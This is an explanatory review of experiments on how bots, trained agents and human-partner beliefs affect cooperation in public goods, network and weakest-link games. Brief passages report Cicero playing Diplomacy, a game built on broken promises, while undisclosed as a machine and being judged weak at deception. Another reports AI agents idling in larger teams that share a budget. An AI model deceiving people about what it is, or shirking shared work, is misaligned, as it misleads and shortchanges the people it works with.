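A player earns 12 tokens more by free riding, whatever the others do. Suppose that A, B and C contribute, D does not, and A retaliates by contributing nothing in the next round. D's earnings fall from 44 to 36, but B's and C's fall by the same amount, from 24 to 16. A earns 12 tokens more than by contributing, so B and C can't tell the retaliation from free riding. If they stop contributing too, everyone earns 20.

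The group can still sustain cooperation if all members play grim trigger. A free rider then earns 44 once and 20 from then on, instead of 32 in every round, so contributing earns at least as much if the continuation probability δ is at least 12/24 = 0.5. With the same multiplier, the threshold is 0.25 for two players and about 0.58 for ten. A bigger problem is that a single player who doesn't contribute ends cooperation for the whole group. If each of the other three players has an 80% chance of contributing in the first round, the chance that all three do is only 51%. With nine others, it is 13%.

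Responsibility is also harder to assign. In a group of four, members who see only that the pot contains 60 tokens can't tell whether one person contributed nothing or everyone contributed 15. People in larger groups tend to feel that their own contribution makes little difference and so free ride more, according to *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*.

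### Rewards and punishments for individual members

If group members can reward or punish each other individually, they can respond to defectors without harming cooperators. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested whether individual rewards and punishments also remove the machine penalty. They had 1,988 people in the United States play the game above for 20 rounds. In some groups, participants knew that the other three members were people. In others, participants believed that the other three were "computer programs that make decisions", although they were actually people.

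In some conditions, members could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another member 12 tokens or take 12 away. One punishment cancels exactly what a free rider gains, but each contributor would prefer someone else to pay for it. Rewarding each other is profitable in itself. If all four members do so, each receives 36 tokens and pays 12 per round.

The table shows how much less people contributed, out of 20 tokens, when they thought their partners were machines:

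| What members could see and do | Machine penalty in tokens (95% range) |
|---|---|
| **See only the group's total** | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| **See each member's contribution** | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| **See contributions and reward** | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| **See contributions and punish** | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| **See contributions and do either** | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions in both kinds of group, so the penalty remained. When members could use both, there was no clear penalty. In groups with supposed machines, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens more than having only one. In groups of known humans, contributions were one token lower with both than with only one, but this difference was not significant. If the drop was real, about a third of the gap closed because people cooperated less with each other. Makovi and colleagues therefore recommend using only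 one of the two, probably rewards, if the aim is to raise cooperation among everyone.

People used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment must have mattered more than its use. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three of them from supposed machines lowered their next contribution, as if to see whether a smaller one would bring the same rewards. They didn't do this with known humans, or with supposed machines once punishment was possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. The ranges for punishment alone and for punishment combined with rewards also overlap, which leaves some doubt about whether the rewards were necessary.

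A program's odd behaviour can't explain the gap, because all the partners were people. But everyone in the "machine" groups believed they were playing with machines. When one person contributed less for that reason, the others got less from the pot and may have cut their own contributions in response. The gap is therefore probably larger than one person's initial reluctance alone would produce, and a real machine that kept contributing might have slowed the decline.

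The penalty may also depend on how many members are machines. In some groups that saw only the total, Makovi and colleagues told participants that just one or two of the others were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups whose members knew that all the others were human.

### Bots that help people change partners

People can also deal with a free rider by leaving. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether simple programs could help them do so. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds online in a network, where each person was at first linked to four or five others, their neighbours. In each round, a player could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give all their neighbours $0.10 each, or pay nothing and give to none of them. After each round, a few players could make or break a link, knowing what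 the other person had just done.

In most conditions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some bots only played the game. Others always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person, which the neighbour could refuse. Participants did not know that there were bots. This is how the share of people who cooperated changed:

| Bots' offers | First round | Last round |
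|---|---|---|
| **No bots** | 65% | 36% |
| **Make or break a link with someone chosen at random** | 67% | 68% |
| **Make a link to a cooperator** | 70% | 32% |
| **Break a link to a defector** | 60% | 79% |

Bots that played tit for tat or always cooperated, without offering any changes, didn't stop the decline in cooperation. The payoffs help explain why tit for tat failed. People had 5.4 neighbours on average, including the bot, so cooperating cost them about $0.27 a round. The bot's cooperation was worth only $0.10, so defecting was still profitable even if the bot responded by defecting too.

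Offering links to cooperators backfired because it gave defectors more people to exploit. Breaking a link is a better punishment than withholding money from a shared pot because it hurts the defector without hurting other cooperators. Each condition had only eight groups, and the most successful one happened to start with the lowest cooperation rate. But the bots still helped in further sessions where people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

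Shirado and Christakis also improved cooperation with a single bot linked to five people. The bot cut its links to defectors, linked to cooperators, and encouraged those cooperators to drop any neighbours who defected. Once a person had only cooperative neighbours, the bot offered them a link to another cooperator. Such introductions can apparently help once people have left the defectors, though they did harm when bots offered them to everyone from the start.

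In 2017, the same two researchers had used bots for a coordination problem in which nobody gained by defecting. Each player in a network had to pick a colour different from their neighbours' colours, and could see only those neighbours. Adding a few bots that held central positions and sometimes picked a colour at random cut the median time to a solution by more than half. The random choices pushed people out of arrangements that suited their immediate neighbours but prevented the whole group from finding a solution.

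### A trained agent that recommends links

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to choose which links to recommend, using up to 50 million rounds with simulated players based on human data. The agent's input was the whole network and everyone's last move. Groups of 16 people then played 15 rounds for real money, with the same costs and benefits per neighbour as in the bot experiment. The players did not know how long the game would last, and they could reject any recommendation.

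Cooperation started at about 70% on average. It ended at 43% in groups whose links never changed, 57% with random recommendations, 61% with a rule that separated cooperators from defectors, and 78% with the trained agent.

Surprisingly, the agent did not isolate defectors. Early in the game it often recommended links between defectors and cooperators, and later it recommended breaking more of these links. It also separated defectors from each other. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated, while cooperators had many.

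Defectors in these groups still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so lower earnings from defection don't explain why they started cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that a wish to be fair or to conform played a part. The small neighbourhoods may also have helped, because cooperating costs $0.10 a round with two neighbours and $0.50 with ten. In the bot experiment, people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate.

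To check that they had understood the agent, McKee and colleagues turned its approach into a simple rule. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 5% of the time in the first round, rising to 72% by the last. When tested in 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the agent. Cooperation fell when the researchers recreated the agent's number of links without regard to who cooperated, so having many links was not enough by itself.

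Separating defectors from cooperators raised cooperation in one study but only slowed its decline in the other. But McKee and colleagues' groups played half as many rounds as those in the earlier experiment and had no bots that always cooperated. Both studies suggest that a machine can achieve more by helping people choose their neighbours than by setting a good example. Only the bot experiment tested whether this still works when people know that the help comes from a machine.

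A machine can also control the money directly. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups of four people shared a common pool for up to 40 rounds. Each round, a program divided some of the pool among the members, who decided how much to return, and the returned amount grew by 40%. When the program gave everyone equal shares, people usually stopped returning money and the pool ran out. When shares depended on what each person had just returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. Some of these groups lasted to the end, but none still had all four members taking part.

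A trained agent did better than these fixed rules. It based how much it gave on how much was left in the pool, and it often stopped giving to individual members, but only briefly. Members took home about 150% more in total than under the best fixed rule, and 65% of groups lasted to the end, mostly with all four members. The agent in effect punished individuals and then forgave them, which members of a group can't do by withholding contributions from a shared pot.

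People can also choose machines as partners. In three experiments with 975 people, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that people did not prefer bots when they couldn't tell which candidates were bots, even though the bots were more generous than humans. Participants credited humans with some of the bots' good behaviour and blamed bots for some of the humans' bad behaviour. When the researchers disclosed which candidates were bots, people chose bots less often at first, but the bots outcompeted humans over time as people learned how each type behaved. This supports disclosure more strongly than most two-player experiments do, because reliable machines can benefit from their reputation only if people can attribute the good behaviour to them.

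### Cicero and alliances in Diplomacy

Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022, had to persuade several people at once in ordinary language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break any promise. They need allies to make progress, but each alliance works against the other players and may end when one ally betrays another.

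Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine.

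Later work suggests that Cicero's success came mainly from its planning rather than its diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, analysed two dozen further games between people and Cicero. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it had difficulty with persuasion and deception, which matter a great deal to the best human players. The researchers concluded that it relied on strategy and had not mastered communication.

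Cicero's score is also a poor measure of how well it cooperated. The players in Diplomacy compete for a fixed total, so a high score for one means lower scores for the others. Because people did not know Cicero was a machine, its success can't show whether they would ally with a player they knew was one.

### Effects on people who don't use AI

AI can affect cooperation even when people make every decision. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports a one-round experiment in Germany that compared two groups of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. One group knew that the ban applied to everyone, while the other learned that some members might be using AI to help them decide.

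Participants first played a public goods game with the payoffs from the example above. They then played a "weakest-link" game, in which each of four people chooses how many of 20 hours to give to a joint project. Each person earns one coin for every hour they keep, plus 1.6 coins for every hour given by the person who gives the fewest. If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32 coins. If one gives only 10 while the others give 20, that person earns 26 and the others earn 16. Nobody gains by giving less than the rest, so the difficulty is trusting everyone to give a lot.

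| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribution to the public good, out of 20 tokens** | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| **Effort in the weakest-link game, out of 20 hours** | 12.6 | 10.4 |

When others might be using AI, contributions were 22% lower and effort was 18% lower. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected effort to rise, because good advice should help people see that they all do best by giving 20 hours. But participants felt less close to members who might use AI and expected less effort from the group. In the public goods game, the share of people willing to match others' contributions did not fall, but these people matched them less fully.

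Some caution towards AI users may be reasonable. When the researchers asked two models for advice 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing to the public good 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times. A person who knows only that others may consult "AI" can't tell which advice those others will get.

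The spread of the contributions suggests that the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four tokens. AI may not be the only cause, since participants in the second group also learned that a ban they were under did not apply to everyone, which they may have found unfair. Allowing some members to use a different aid, such as advice from a human expert, would help separate these explanations. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, by contrast, people who knew that others might hand their decision to ChatGPT showed no sign of penalizing them.

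Giving each person a separate AI agent may lead to worse group outcomes than having one agent serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found this in simulations where agents shared resources such as a clinic's calendar. When teams of agents shared a computing budget, agents in larger teams were also less likely to do anything, much as people free ride more in larger groups.

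### Habits that carry over to other people

Playing with a machine may also change how people treat the next person they meet. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied this in two experiments with 4,171 people in the United States. Participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program that they believed was either a bot or a person. The program either always cooperated, always defected, played tit for tat or moved at random. Participants then played ten rounds with a new human partner.

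People who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the new person, whatever strategy the program had used. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate an estimated 42% or so of the time in the first experiment and about 53% in the second. The second estimate is more reliable because people in the first experiment who had played a supposed bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also a bot, which could explain some of the drop. There was no such difference in the second experiment.

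The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next one. In the second experiment, people who had faced tit for tat were more cooperative with their new partner than people who had faced random moves, but the difference disappeared about halfway through the ten rounds. The harm from a partner who always defected appeared more slowly and lasted to the end. A bot's strategy had about as strong an effect on later cooperation as a supposed person's, so a well-designed bot can offset some of the harm. According to the estimates, people who had played a tit for tat bot were initially more cooperative than those who had played a supposed person who moved at random.

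Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy with a bot and carry this attitude into the next game. Participants reported less empathy when they expected to play with a bot, and this accounted for part of the later difference in cooperation. But no group went straight to the second game, so the experiments can't show whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative than they would otherwise have been or playing with a supposed person made them more so. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human-bot and human-human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found that adding bots to a network changed how people judged generosity as well as how they behaved. A bot that cooperates well with its own partner could therefore still affect cooperation elsewhere in the group, and an experiment that measures only their shared game would miss this effect.
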